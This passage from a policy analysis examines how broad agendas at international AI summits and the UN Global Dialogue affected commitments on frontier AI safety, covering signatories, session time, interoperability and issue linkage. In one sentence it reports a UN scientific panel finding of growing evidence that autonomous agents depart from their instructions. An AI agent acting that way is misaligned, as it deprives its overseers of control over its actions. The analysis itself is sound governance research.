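A year later, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, rejected centralised oversight of AI in a speech in New Delhi and offered other countries American technology to build their own AI industries on. The United States then endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which contains no obligations and does not discuss severe risks. This fits the view that governments now have to keep security out of a text if they want the United States to endorse it, although the United States may just have seen no reason to refuse this one.

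### Rivalry with China

China and the United States have endorsed the same summit declaration only twice. China attended the ministers' meeting in Seoul but did not join the agreement, as MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reported.

| Text | United States | China | Shared plan to define severe risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | Signed | Signed | No |
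| Seoul Ministerial Statement | Signed | Attended but did not join | Yes |
| Paris Statement | Refused | Signed | No |
| New Delhi Declaration | Endorsed | Endorsed | No |

China stayed out of the only text with a plan for shared thresholds. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, but they are consistent with the two rivals being able to agree only on general statements. If that is right, a summit that included both would have struggled to produce specific commitments on frontier security even if it had discussed nothing else.

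Rivalry does not explain why the Paris text was so weak. Without the United States, the signatories could have written a stronger passage on severe risks, and China had accepted the word "catastrophic" at Bletchley. But France did not know until late that the United States would refuse to sign, and may have weakened the text in the hope of persuading it.

### Why did Seoul do better?

Seoul is the hardest case for the displacement argument to explain, because its broad agenda did not prevent specific safety commitments. Transformer attributes the success of the first two summits to the relatively small number of countries involved. The small leaders' group in Seoul could explain the network of institutes, which ten countries and the EU agreed on in a single online session, but it cannot explain the thresholds, which came from 27 countries and the EU, or the frameworks, which companies promised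 without any vote by governments.

The Seoul summit was still small compared with Paris. Britain had limited the Bletchley summit to about 100 people from 30 countries, while France invited more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries. CSIS thinks the larger size made consensus much harder, so size may explain part of the difference between Seoul and Paris.

The Seoul summit also set aside time for safety. On the second day, ministers, who were senior enough to approve a text, met to discuss safety, sustainability and resilience. This is some evidence that protected time helps. Britain, as co-host, had an institute with £100 million of initial funding and an interest in building on its own earlier summit.

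The commitments were also easier to make than they look. Companies only had to describe their own conduct, several already had policies to copy, and any company that disliked the text could stay away. The ministers agreed to prepare proposals on thresholds but put off setting them. The Seoul summit set out specific next steps but left the most difficult decisions to the Paris summit, which had a new host with different plans.

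Britain's politics may have mattered too. Sunak's party lost power in July 2024, less than two months after Seoul. Ritchie and his co-authors note that the new government promised to regulate the most advanced AI but had not done so when they wrote in 2025. The plan relied on governments to keep pursuing it, and by the time of the Paris summit it had lost two of its most powerful supporters, because the leaders who had signed the Bletchley Declaration for Britain and the United States were both out of office.

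### How much can displacement explain?

The broader agenda explains little or none of what happened to most of the commitments. The report and the network continued through both broad summits. Anthropic gave up its pledge because of competitors, and the United States rejected the Paris text because it disliked the contents. Twelve companies published their frameworks even though the organisers in Paris gave them no session, and a lack of ministers' time did not stop the other eight from publishing theirs.

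The thresholds are the exception, because they needed sustained work by officials and then a decision by ministers, and they disappeared just as the agenda grew. Displacement probably contributed, but other possible causes were the host's desire for investment, the loss of two governments that had supported the plan, and the difficulty of the task. Any of these could have been enough to stop the work. Without evidence about who was working on what in late 2024, it is reasonable to treat displacement as a minor cause of the overall change but possibly a major cause of the thresholds' disappearance.

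The broad agenda may also have contributed by making it easier for hosts to neglect frontier safety without admitting it. Singh could truthfully say that the subject was still on the agenda, because one of his seven groups had it in its title. The host of a summit devoted only to safety would have had to explain what had happened to the thresholds.

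## How do interoperability and capacity-building share the UN agenda with safety?

Governments jointly agreed on the purpose and topics of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, rather than leaving the choice to a single host. All 193 UN members could attend its first meeting, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries came, with more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The Dialogue is therefore a better guide than the summits to what governments as a whole want to discuss. Its two-day agenda had to cover safety, interoperability and capacity-building.

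### What governments agreed to discuss

Governments set the terms in UN General Assembly resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*. The Assembly adopted it without a vote on 26 August 2025, so no government objected strongly enough to demand one.

The resolution set up two bodies, both limited to non-military AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years and write an annual report. It must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel can describe a danger but is not supposed to tell governments what to do about it. The Global Dialogue is a yearly meeting where governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups hear the panel's findings and discuss cooperation.

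The Dialogue's stated aim is to help AI contribute to the UN's sustainable development goals and to close digital divides within and between countries. Under that aim, governments listed seven topics:

- safe, secure and trustworthy AI
- gaps in capacity
- social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications
- interoperability of governance approaches
- human rights
- transparency, accountability and human oversight
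- open-source software, open data and open models

Safety comes first in the list, but as one of several contributions to development. The resolution does not mention frontier AI or catastrophic risk.

Governments also limited the Dialogue to two days a year, required it to take place alongside another UN meeting, and gave it no new staff, so its secretariat relies on the UN's existing resources. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, choose the main topics and write a summary. If the displacement argument is right, safety should lose out at a meeting with at most two days for seven topics.

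### How much time each theme received

The first co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, grouped the seven topics into four themes. In the UN's *Draft Note on themes and structure of the Global Dialogue*, they proposed two hours for each theme. The programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gives the final times.

| Theme | Topics from the resolution | Draft | Final programme |
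|---|---|---|---|
| AI opportunities and implications | Social, economic and other implications | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Bridging AI divides | Capacity gaps; open-source software, data and models | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Safety; interoperability | 2 hours | 3 hours |
| Human rights | Human rights; transparency, accountability and oversight | 2 hours | 3 hours |

The theme with safety in its title had three of the ten hours of thematic discussion, and the theme with capacity-building had two. The safety and human rights themes each gained an hour after the draft, and the other two gained none.

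The sessions also ran in pairs, with opportunities alongside capacity-building on the first afternoon and safety alongside human rights the next morning. A delegation with only one AI specialist could therefore send that person to the sessions on both safety and capacity-building, but had to choose between safety and human rights.

Ministers had much less time. The government segments of the plenary lasted three and a half hours in total, or about 77 seconds for each of the 163 delegations if all had spoken for equally long. Removing topics from the agenda would not have changed that figure, because it depends on the number of speakers, which can be large in any forum open to every state.

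The title of those plenary segments also changed, from the co-chairs' draft, "Advancing inclusive and interoperable AI governance approaches", to one beginning "Harnessing the benefits of AI for all". Both titles included interoperability but not safety.

### Why safety and interoperability shared a session

The resolution lists safety and interoperability as separate topics, but the session recorded in the UN's *Thematic discussion 3* paired them. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said at the start that questions about safety and trust had to be linked to the practical question of how different governance approaches could work across borders. A safety rule in one country does little good if a developer can avoid it by moving to another.

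Safety had only part of the three hours given to the combined theme. The opening panel had 25 minutes for five speakers, and all three of the moderator's questions were about interoperability. She asked which existing frameworks could serve as a foundation, where fragmentation was already causing problems, and how to build in compatibility from the start. A member of the Scientific Panel used her three minutes to describe gaps in the evidence on AI. The moderator stopped her before she could say who bore the costs, but the panel member returned to that point in her closing minute.

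Some displacement may therefore have occurred within the theme, even though the theme as a whole did well. Measuring it would require sorting all the speeches in the session by subject, and many would be hard to classify. Latvia's delegate, for example, discussed independent testing of high-risk systems, disinformation in training data and the poor performance of AI in small languages, all under the heading of trustworthy AI.

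### What the consultation found

Organisations and individuals sent more than 1,500 written submissions before the Dialogue. ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) reported that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This suggests that the Dialogue's development focus reflects what most governments want. If so, a longer meeting might not have produced more work on frontier security, because governments could have spent the extra day on skills and computing power.

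The ranking is easy to over-interpret. The questionnaire, included in the OECD's reply (2026), asked respondents to choose up to four topics as priorities for urgent action. Safety, capacity-building and interoperability were separate options, so a government could choose all three. ITU gave the order of the topics but not the margins between them. The respondents were also self-selected. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that civil society accounted for the largest share of submissions and that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa.

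Governments' statements in Geneva were consistent with their ranking. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), which compares the statements, found that universal access to AI was the only recurring theme on which the UN might obtain commitments. Governments said very little about which forum should keep AI from becoming a risk to peace or security. They were divided on human rights, which the EU, Australia and Uruguay mentioned explicitly and the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, did not mention.

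In *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, called for financing, measurable progress and capacity-building, as many developing countries did. The Global South Alliance, a civil society coalition, also wanted limits on AI. In *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), it called for agreed definitions of "AI red lines", meaning uses that everyone would treat as unacceptable. Its red lines concerned human rights, democracy and social well-being, so they would not necessarily cover a model that helps someone make a pathogen.

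A government may also put capacity-building first because it can do little about safety without that capacity. Costa Rica's representative, who co-chaired the session on safety, said that 118 countries had no meaningful part in the main international discussions on AI governance, and that fewer than a third of developing countries had a national AI strategy. A ministry whose staff cannot interpret tests of frontier models has good reason to ask for training before it negotiates over test results. Its first choice in a questionnaire would then be weak evidence of how seriously it takes the risks.

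Aneja and Gupta were more critical, and thought that placing opportunities and capacity ahead of safety and human rights reflected an assumption that more access to AI is always desirable. The order of the themes may well show what the organisers valued, but it did not reduce the session time for safety.

The co-chairs did not simply follow governments' ranking either, since they gave safety more time than capacity-building. Governments' preferences had a stronger influence on the resolution, which made development the purpose of the whole Dialogue almost a year before anyone had to divide up its two days.

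### What the scientists and Guterres said about frontier risk

The UN panel published its first findings, the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), on 1 July, five days before the Dialogue. Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the *International AI Safety Report*, co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. Its 40 members come from every region, so their warnings have a different standing from those of a British or American institute.

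*UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause 'Catastrophic Harm'* (Shein, 2026) reports the panel's conclusion that no one can currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. A delegate from the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, told the safety session that the panel had found no scientific guarantee that autonomous agents would follow their instructions, and growing evidence of agents departing from them.

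The report covered much else, including the economy, human rights, culture and child safety. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) highlights the report's finding that the capacity of AI agents to carry out software tasks doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control them lag behind. The panel estimated that about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers is in the United States and 15% is in China. Its co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought this would politicise the evidence.

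In his opening speech, transcribed in the UN's *Setting the Scene*, UN secretary-general António Guterres recommended four priorities: safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. Under safety, he called for "common baselines for frontier systems" and common methods to evaluate and verify risks. This was close to the shared thresholds that ministers in Seoul had planned.

He then devoted about three-quarters of the safety passage to children. He proposed an AI Child Safety Pledge under which companies would test systems for children before release, keep them from generating sexual images of children, and connect children in distress to human help. His red lines were about human rights and human decisions in areas such as justice and policing. He used "transparency" mainly to mean disclosure of the carbon, water and land that AI companies use.

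Guterres also had more to offer on some priorities than on others. On capacity-building, he announced that more than 20 countries had nominated centres for a new UN-supported network, and he promised recommendations for a global fund to pay for skills, data and computing power. He had a disclosure initiative for the environment, but no pledge, network or fund for frontier systems.

Capacity-building also has broad institutional support within the UN. The UN's *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* records that a UNESCO official told the second day's plenary that there were 623 initiatives across 66 UN entities. Only 87 involved more than one entity, so much of this work may overlap. This scale fits the idea that easier topics prevail, although the initiatives have their own staff and do not necessarily take people away from work on frontier security.

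### What the co-chairs recorded

The co-chairs published their summary in September. Its four areas of "emerging convergence", reproduced in UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, correspond closely to the four themes:

| Theme | What the co-chairs recorded as convergence |
|---|---|
| AI opportunities and implications | AI holds promise for development, if people weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access |
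| Bridging AI divides | Countries need investment, cooperation, skills and access to technology |
| Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | No one can govern AI alone, and cooperation should advance inclusive and interoperable approaches |
| Human rights | Human rights, and in particular the protection of children, need attention throughout the life of an AI system |

Only the interoperability half of the theme that combined safety and interoperability appears in the four areas of convergence. None of the areas mentions frontier AI, severe risks, dangerous capabilities or model testing, and none reflects the scientists' warning about catastrophic harm or Guterres's call for common baselines.

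Disagreement is a better explanation for this than a lack of session time, because a list of convergences leaves out whatever participants discussed without agreeing. Capacity-building had an hour less than the safety theme, but the co-chairs still recorded detailed agreement on it. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) notes that the co-chairs acknowledged in their summary that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". The centre also thinks that the co-chairs had to work carefully to keep every government involved, including when they designed the themes.

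The level of American participation would also have limited any agreement on frontier risk. The United States sent a senior adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. Aneja and Gupta overstate when they describe the country as absent, but it did not send anyone likely to negotiate over tests of American models.

Some experts who discussed the Dialogue with Tanner and colleagues later that month found it abstract. Several others were more positive and thought the panel's report had given the UN a diagnosis that covered safety and security as well as capacity-building. A broad UN process had put catastrophic risk in front of every government, through its scientists rather than through an agreement between governments.

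The next co-chairs, from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, face a harder task than the first co-chairs, who could write their own summary. They have to seek agreement among governments on "common understandings" about priority areas, before or at the second Dialogue in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The result will feed into a UN review of digital cooperation that September, when governments may also decide whether to continue the Dialogue. If the common understandings also omit frontier risk, it will be clearer that governments could not or would not agree to include it.

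### What interoperability work consists of

Making countries' AI rules work together involves comparing requirements, collecting information in the same form and testing models in the same way.

Officials usually begin comparing two frameworks with a mapping, in which they match each requirement in one with its nearest equivalent in the other and list what is left over. Japan is working with Singapore and other members of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, to map the G7's Hiroshima Process against ASEAN's framework for advanced models. Yoichi Iida, an adviser to the Japanese government, told the safety session that they had found many more similarities than gaps, and that social and cultural differences explained most of the gaps.

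A mapping can make two frameworks look more alike than they are. Syed Ahmed of Infosys, an Indian technology company, said the company had tried and failed to automate mapping with an AI model. The EU's AI Act and a standard from ISO, the international standards body, both require "transparency". Ahmed explained that the ISO standard requires the developer to be able to explain the model, while the EU law requires a company to have evidence such as system logs. An engineer might meet one requirement without doing anything towards the other. Ahmed concluded that a useful mapping has to go two or three levels down, to the individual steps a company must take.

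An adviser to the Emirati foreign ministry gave the term "high-risk" as a similar example. The EU mainly assigns risk levels by use, American rules tend to be voluntary and to cover particular sectors, and some other countries require companies to register algorithms or label content. The same model can face strict rules in one country and light ones in another.

A shared reporting form avoids some of this work, because a company answers one set of questions for everyone. Under the G7's reporting framework for the Hiroshima code of conduct, companies describe how they assess and reduce the risks of advanced AI, and readers can compare the answers. Participation is voluntary, and a company's description of its own practices is not an independent check. Officials updated the framework in May 2026. According to Tanner and colleagues, it now draws on additional data sources, and efforts are under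 way to have companies and governments use the OECD's existing categories for AI incidents.

G7 leaders did not mention the framework in the texts of their Évian summit a month later, although they did discuss incident sharing. Officials had continued their work without attention from leaders, much as the safety institutes did after the Paris summit. That attention would matter more if governments wanted to make the reports compulsory.

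Common test methods need more technical detail, such as how many attempts a model gets at each test. Suppose two countries test the same model on a step in making a dangerous virus, and it gets the step right in 10% of attempts. The first country gives the model one attempt at each test, so it records success 10% of the time. The second gives it ten attempts and counts the test as a success if any of them works. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Under a shared threshold of 50%, the model would be classed as safe in the first country and dangerous in the second, even though both had followed their own rules correctly.

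The government institutes that test models together first have to agree on the number of attempts, the tools and the scoring. Each institute can then check another's results or rely on them. Their joint guidance from 2026 is interoperability work of this kind.

### When interoperability competes with frontier security

Gill listed four problems with fragmented rules. Two are relevant to catastrophic risk: developers can move to countries with weak oversight, and it can be hard to establish who is responsible when an AI system causes harm across borders. The other two were the burden on small companies and researchers who have to follow several sets of rules, and the pressure on weaker states to copy rules that do not suit them. Reducing these last two problems may be worthwhile, but it would do little to prevent a catastrophe.

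Much of the demand for interoperability comes from businesses. Infosys told the session that working in many countries made compliance a heavy burden, and the accounting firm EY reported very strong demand for compatible rules. Postal services want compatible AI systems because one operator's automated customs decision affects the next operator. A government could work on such problems for years without considering whether a model can help with a biological attack.

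As with other topics, this work competes with frontier security only if the same officials do both. A ministry's AI specialists might spend six months matching their country's documentation rules to the EU's instead of working on tests for dangerous capabilities. But a standards agency could do the matching with its own staff, leaving those specialists free to work on the tests. The Geneva programme does not show which arrangement is more common.

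In *The Three Temptations Facing the UN's First Global AI Dialogue in Geneva*, Komaitis (2026) warned against avoiding security, because the most important conversations would then take place elsewhere. But he also warned against letting it dominate. Once governments treat every question as one of national security, he argued, they share less and technical collaboration becomes harder. That would damage work on common tests, including those that security agreements need.

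### When it supplies what security agreements need

An agreement to limit dangerous AI has to specify what counts as dangerous and how to detect it. Companies currently measure biological risk against different baselines, and governments have not completed the shared thresholds they planned in Seoul. Officials who agree on terms, tests and scoring are therefore settling part of what a security agreement would need, even if their immediate aim is to make trade cheaper.

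Incident reporting is a good example. The Emirati adviser pointed out that regulators have no guaranteed way to learn of a safety failure in another country before it happens again. Several organisations track incidents, but they have no legal duty to report them or to recognise each other's records. If countries used the same definition of a serious incident, a warning from one could prompt checks in the others. Tanner and colleagues report that California and New York have already coordinated their definitions, and California's law covers four categories of risk.

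Sharing definitions does not make governments willing to act on them. The Emirati adviser thought a single standard might be weakened to whatever every country would accept. Some experts told Tanner and colleagues that the United States and China may develop separate standards for AI agents. A Chinese state research academy launched its own initiative for pooling test methods at a UN-organised summit that July. If each rival builds a group around its own tests, countries within each group will cooperate more easily, but the two most important governments will still lack test results that both accept.

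Secrecy also limits what governments can share. A useful test of whether an AI model can help someone make biological weapons contains information that governments do not want to publish, so they cannot share it with 193 countries as they could a form for reporting energy use. Experts in the same discussions suggested separating what companies disclose to everyone from what they give to evaluators. The UN could provide a common definition, but a few trusted institutes would still have to hold the most sensitive tests.

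Costa Rica's co-chair proposed a modest start, which she called "minimal viable interoperability". Before the 2027 Dialogue, countries would work on shared terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documentation, compatible incident reports and tests in more languages. She noted that models often perform less safely in languages with little digital data, so these tests could reveal safeguards that work in English but fail in Creole. Her list does not name weapons or loss of control. Negotiators could add both to the risk categories and incident reports, but this would take some extra work and probably make agreement much harder to reach.

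## What is gained when a broad agenda brings in more states?

Preventing an AI catastrophe may eventually require help from governments that have no frontier developers today. A terrorist group could run a freely downloadable model in any country, and a company that dislikes the rules at home could move its data centres to a country that has no such rules. Defenders of broad agendas argue that governments won't help a process that ignores what they want from AI. Many governments want skills and computing power first, as they showed when they ranked capacity-building above safety before the UN Dialogue. Summits on catastrophic risk alone might soon have attracted only a few rich countries.

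Defenders of a broad agenda claim that wider participation brings legitimacy, a chance to trade access to technology for restraint, better knowledge of the risks, and a forum already in place when a crisis comes.

### Who signed each text

The number of signatories has risen since Bletchley, with a dip in Seoul.

| Text | States | Organisations | Missing, out of the US, China and Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
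| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 | EU | None |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders), 2024 | 10 | EU | China |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | 27 | EU | China |
| Paris Statement, 2025 | 58 | EU, African Union Commission | US, Britain |
| New Delhi Declaration, 21 February 2026 | 86 | EU, IFAD | None |
| New Delhi Declaration, 24 February 2026 | 89 | EU, IFAD | None |

China could not join the leaders' declaration in Seoul because the hosts had invited it only to the ministers' meeting, as CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* explains. It took part in the talks at that meeting but did not sign the ministers' statement, The Independent reported. The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris text, each for its own reasons, but both endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, as did China.

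Many news reports said that 88 countries had endorsed the New Delhi text. On the day India issued it, 86 countries had endorsed it, along with the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The mistake probably came from the official wording, "88 countries and international organisations", which News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) repeated. The New Indian Express' *88 nations endorse AI Impact Summit declaration in New Delhi* (2026) reported around 88 countries along with several international organisations, which counts the organisations twice. Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) put "88 Countries" in its headline, although the article quoted the minister's figure of 86 countries and two organisations. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined within three days, according to IANS's *91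 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026), which brought the number of countries to 89.

The later summits gained some states and lost others. Of the 28 countries that signed at Bletchley, 22 signed in Paris and 26 endorsed the New Delhi text, all but Nigeria and Türkiye. Seven states that had signed in Paris, including Nigeria and South Africa, are absent from the list published with the AI Impact Summit (2026) declaration. Even so, the number of African states rose from 3 at Bletchley to 7 in Paris and 12 in New Delhi. Russia and Iran endorsed a summit text for the first time in New Delhi.

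It is hard to tell how much the broader agenda contributed to this growth, because the guest list and the demands on signatories also changed. Britain invited about 30 countries to Bletchley, so it could not have collected 86 signatures. About 118 countries took part in New Delhi, according to The Week's *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026), and about 30 of them had not endorsed the declaration when India issued it. No government has invited every country to a summit on catastrophic risk alone, so nobody knows how many would come.

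### Legitimacy

In 2024, an expert group appointed by the UN secretary-general looked at membership in seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. The group's UN report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, found that seven of the UN's 193 members belonged to all of them and 118, mostly in the Global South, belonged to none. The experts warned that a few companies in a few countries were developing a technology whose effects might be imposed on most people without their consent.

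Draft slides published by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency, show that 118 countries belonged to none of the initiatives and another 44 belonged to only one or two. Nine of the 118 were among the top 60 AI nations, so exclusion was not limited to countries with little AI of their own.

The count makes AI diplomacy look more exclusive than it is. The seven countries in every initiative are the members of the G7, and the sample included a G7 statement that only they could sign. The experts acknowledge in a note in the United Nations report that they left out UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions on AI. All three came from bodies with nearly universal membership. Many of the 118 countries were outside because groups such as the G7 restrict their membership, and a longer list of topics would not have changed that.

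At least 14 of the 89 countries that endorsed the New Delhi summit's declaration must have come from the 118 that had belonged to none of the initiatives, since only 75 had belonged to any. But 104 UN members had not endorsed the declaration. The UN Dialogue drew far more governments and has a better claim to represent the world.

Legitimacy could have practical value for frontier security. A government that helped write the rules on reporting AI incidents has less reason to dismiss them as the work of a rich countries' cartel, and may be quicker to pass on a warning. But this requires participating governments to have some influence over the text. The wording on security in New Delhi was settled before the summit, and it isn't clear how many governments influenced it.

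Some people from the Global South thought the summit had done too little for them. Data Privacy Brasil's *Global AI Governance* called it a missed opportunity, although President Lula da Silva had raised risks including autonomous weapons and disinformation in his speech. At a session in New Delhi, recorded in Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026), Kenya's technology envoy Philip Thigo said that "the global north of artificial intelligence is two countries and a few companies". If he is right, even most of the wealthy countries in the older initiatives have little influence over frontier AI, and a poorer country gains even less by signing.

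### Access in return for restraint

Issue linkage means bargaining over several issues together, so that a state concedes on one in return for a gain on another. It may be the best argument for a broad agenda, because negotiators have much less to trade when a meeting covers only one subject.

Suppose one country would gain 5 points from receiving computing power but lose 3 by letting inspectors into its data centres. A second country would lose 2 points by supplying the computing power but gain 4 from the inspections.

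| What they negotiate | First country | Second country | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections alone | −3 | +4 | First country refuses |
| Computing power alone | +5 | −2 | Second country refuses |
| Both together | +2 | +2 | Both accept |

The exchange works only if each country's concession is conditional on the other's. If the second country supplies the computing power and asks for nothing in return, the first has no new reason to accept inspectors, and the second has given up its best means of persuasion.

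The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, is the best-known security agreement of this kind. States without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and members agreed to share equipment, materials and knowledge. The five states that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 kept them but promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

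This was a bargain because many countries wanted reactors and nuclear medicine, a few could supply them, and the same treaty linked that supply to the promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Members may not supply nuclear material or specialised equipment to a state without nuclear weapons unless inspections cover the material, so a state that broke its promise risked losing access to these supplies. The treaty has more than 180 members, although India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

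Access to civil nuclear technology was only one reason states joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Many governments gave up the option of nuclear weapons because they wanted their neighbours to do the same, or because they relied on American or Soviet protection. Both sides also have complaints about the bargain. States without weapons say that the nuclear powers have not disarmed as promised. In 2008, supplier countries agreed to sell civil nuclear technology to India, which had nuclear weapons and had never joined the treaty, so a state could evidently get much of the benefit without giving up its weapons.

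Sharing technology can also make the original danger worse. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found in a 2009 study that countries receiving civil nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, particularly if they faced military threats. Similarly, a country that receives computing power and training to improve its hospitals could use some of that help to develop dangerous AI models.

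Governments discussed several issues at each summit, which is a condition for linking them, but none of the summit texts contains an exchange like the one in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In Seoul, ministers put severe-risk thresholds and help for developing countries in the same statement, but neither depended on the other. In Paris, governments launched their public-interest AI platform without asking its users for any restraint. In New Delhi, they took note of a charter on access to AI resources that is voluntary on both sides.

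The nuclear bargain would be difficult to copy for AI. The Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly restricted countries without nuclear weapons, which agreed not to acquire them. With frontier AI, the most urgent restraint would have to come from the United States, China and their companies, which already have the technology and do not need anyone to give them access. This difficulty underlies Velasco's question about what an AI superpower would gain from such talks.

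Other countries have things that frontier developers want, such as customers, electricity, sites for data centres and minerals for chips, and they could make access to these depend on outside testing. In the Singh and Cuéllar podcast, Cuéllar suggested that companies agreed in Seoul to testing partly because people adopt a technology faster when they think it is safe. By that reasoning, a large group of buyers could have more influence over testing than any one of them. A small developing country that refused an untested model on its own would probably go without it.

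Governments are already combining technology and security in smaller deals. Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reported that India, the United States and eight other countries signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains in November 2026. The declaration also covers cooperation on AI infrastructure, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India Joins US-Led Pact on AI Supply Chains* (2026). Its security aims mainly concern supplies of chips and minerals amid competition with China. Securing these supplies does not stop a model from helping someone make a pathogen, but the pact suggests that access to technology can persuade governments to cooperate on security.

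### Wider knowledge of the risks

Researchers outside the main AI countries can find problems that developers miss. At the launch of a new research network in New Delhi, Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave the example of a pregnant woman who says her waters have broken. In some local languages, the literal translation is "thrown away water", so a medical chatbot might not recognise an emergency. Abhishek Singh told the same session that developers test most models mainly in English, while India alone has 22 official languages.

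The network also shows how the meaning of safety can change as more people join the discussion. Before the summit, its founders described it to Transformer as the Global South Research Network on AI Safety, but they launched it as the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI. Urvashi Aneja, whose organisation Digital Futures Lab is one of the founders, announced five projects for the first year:

- tests of how well models work in different languages
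- a classification of gender-related harms
- guidance for governments that buy AI systems
- better methods of evaluation, including of effects on jobs
- tests of AI tools for health workers

None of these is about biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. The network is also preparing a Global South AI Safety Report, which it hopes to publish before the Geneva summit. Digital Futures Lab's *Issue #32* (2026) says the report will examine how people in the Global South build and use AI, categorize the resulting harms and look for gaps in existing safety frameworks. In its submission to the UN Dialogue, the network asked for independent evaluation and more attention to environmental harm and the concentration of power.

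This work could still help with frontier security. A team that can test a model for bad medical advice in Swahili could later test whether the model refuses Swahili requests to explain how to culture a virus. The project on government purchasing could give ministries a way to demand such tests before they buy. Thigo said that Kenya was the only Global South member of the network of government safety institutes, which means that few of these countries have an institute in the network to teach them the methods.

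Niki Iliadis of The Future Society, which works on AI governance, told Transformer that the AI safety field had historically done a poor job of bringing the Global South into the conversation. The New Delhi summit gave the field an audience for its concerns. But countries can learn about catastrophic risk only if someone presents it, and the main declaration did not. The Centre for Communication Governance, a research centre at National Law University Delhi, warns that the move from safety to innovation could harm countries where bias and low digital literacy are persistent problems. A broad agenda may therefore do less for these countries' own safety concerns than its defenders suggest.

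### A forum that already exists

An expert on international governance told Transformer that the most important thing about the New Delhi summit was that it took place. He imagined something bad happening in 2029 and everyone agreeing to respond. "We'll be very grateful to have a summit series at that point," he said.

The G20 is a good precedent. Its finance ministers and central bankers had been meeting since 1999, mostly with little public attention. Two months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, their countries' leaders met in Washington for the first G20 summit. They did not have to negotiate over whom to invite, and their officials already knew one another. The G7 would have been less suitable because it left out China, India and Brazil.

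Broad agendas probably help keep the AI summits going until they are needed, since France and India might not have hosted a summit limited to catastrophic risk.

But a forum that survives may still be of little use in a crisis. The summit series has no secretariat and no rule for calling an emergency meeting, and its next regular meeting could be more than a year away. The host could arrange a video call, as Britain and South Korea did for the leaders' session in Seoul. To get much out of it, the leaders would need officials who understand frontier AI, a list of people to contact and some agreement on what counts as a serious incident. The G20 could act quickly in 2008 because its officials had already been working on finance. If AI summits spend the years before a crisis on investment and skills, the officials who have to respond may know little about loss of control.

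### Does a larger group have to agree on less?

In the 1990s, the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom described a trade-off between the breadth of an agreement and its depth, meaning how much it makes states change what they would otherwise have done. If all members must follow the same rule, bringing in reluctant states weakens the rule. Downs and his colleagues suggested starting with the states that want to do the most and admitting others later.

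Suppose that five states would accept at most 30, 25, 20, 10 and 2 days of outside testing for each new model, and that every member has to agree to the rule.

| Arrangement | Days accepted by each state | Total days |
|---|---|---|
| Three keenest states, one rule | 20, 20, 20 | 60 |
| All five states, one rule | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 10 |
| All five states, different obligations | 30, 25, 20, 10, 2 | 87 |

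Adding two reluctant states under a single rule cuts testing from 20 days to 2. The loss would be smaller if a majority could decide, because testing would then fall from 25 days, the middle preference among the three keenest states, to 20 days, the middle preference among all five.

In a 2004 article, Michael Gilligan, another political scientist, argued that the trade-off comes from assuming that every state must do the same thing. If states may accept different obligations, as in the last row, a reluctant newcomer does not reduce what the others do. Under the Montreal Protocol, for example, developing countries that used few ozone-depleting chemicals got an extra ten years to phase them out, and richer countries later set up a fund to help them pay for it. Almost every country joined, and the protocol still required large cuts. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also has different obligations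 for states with and without nuclear weapons.

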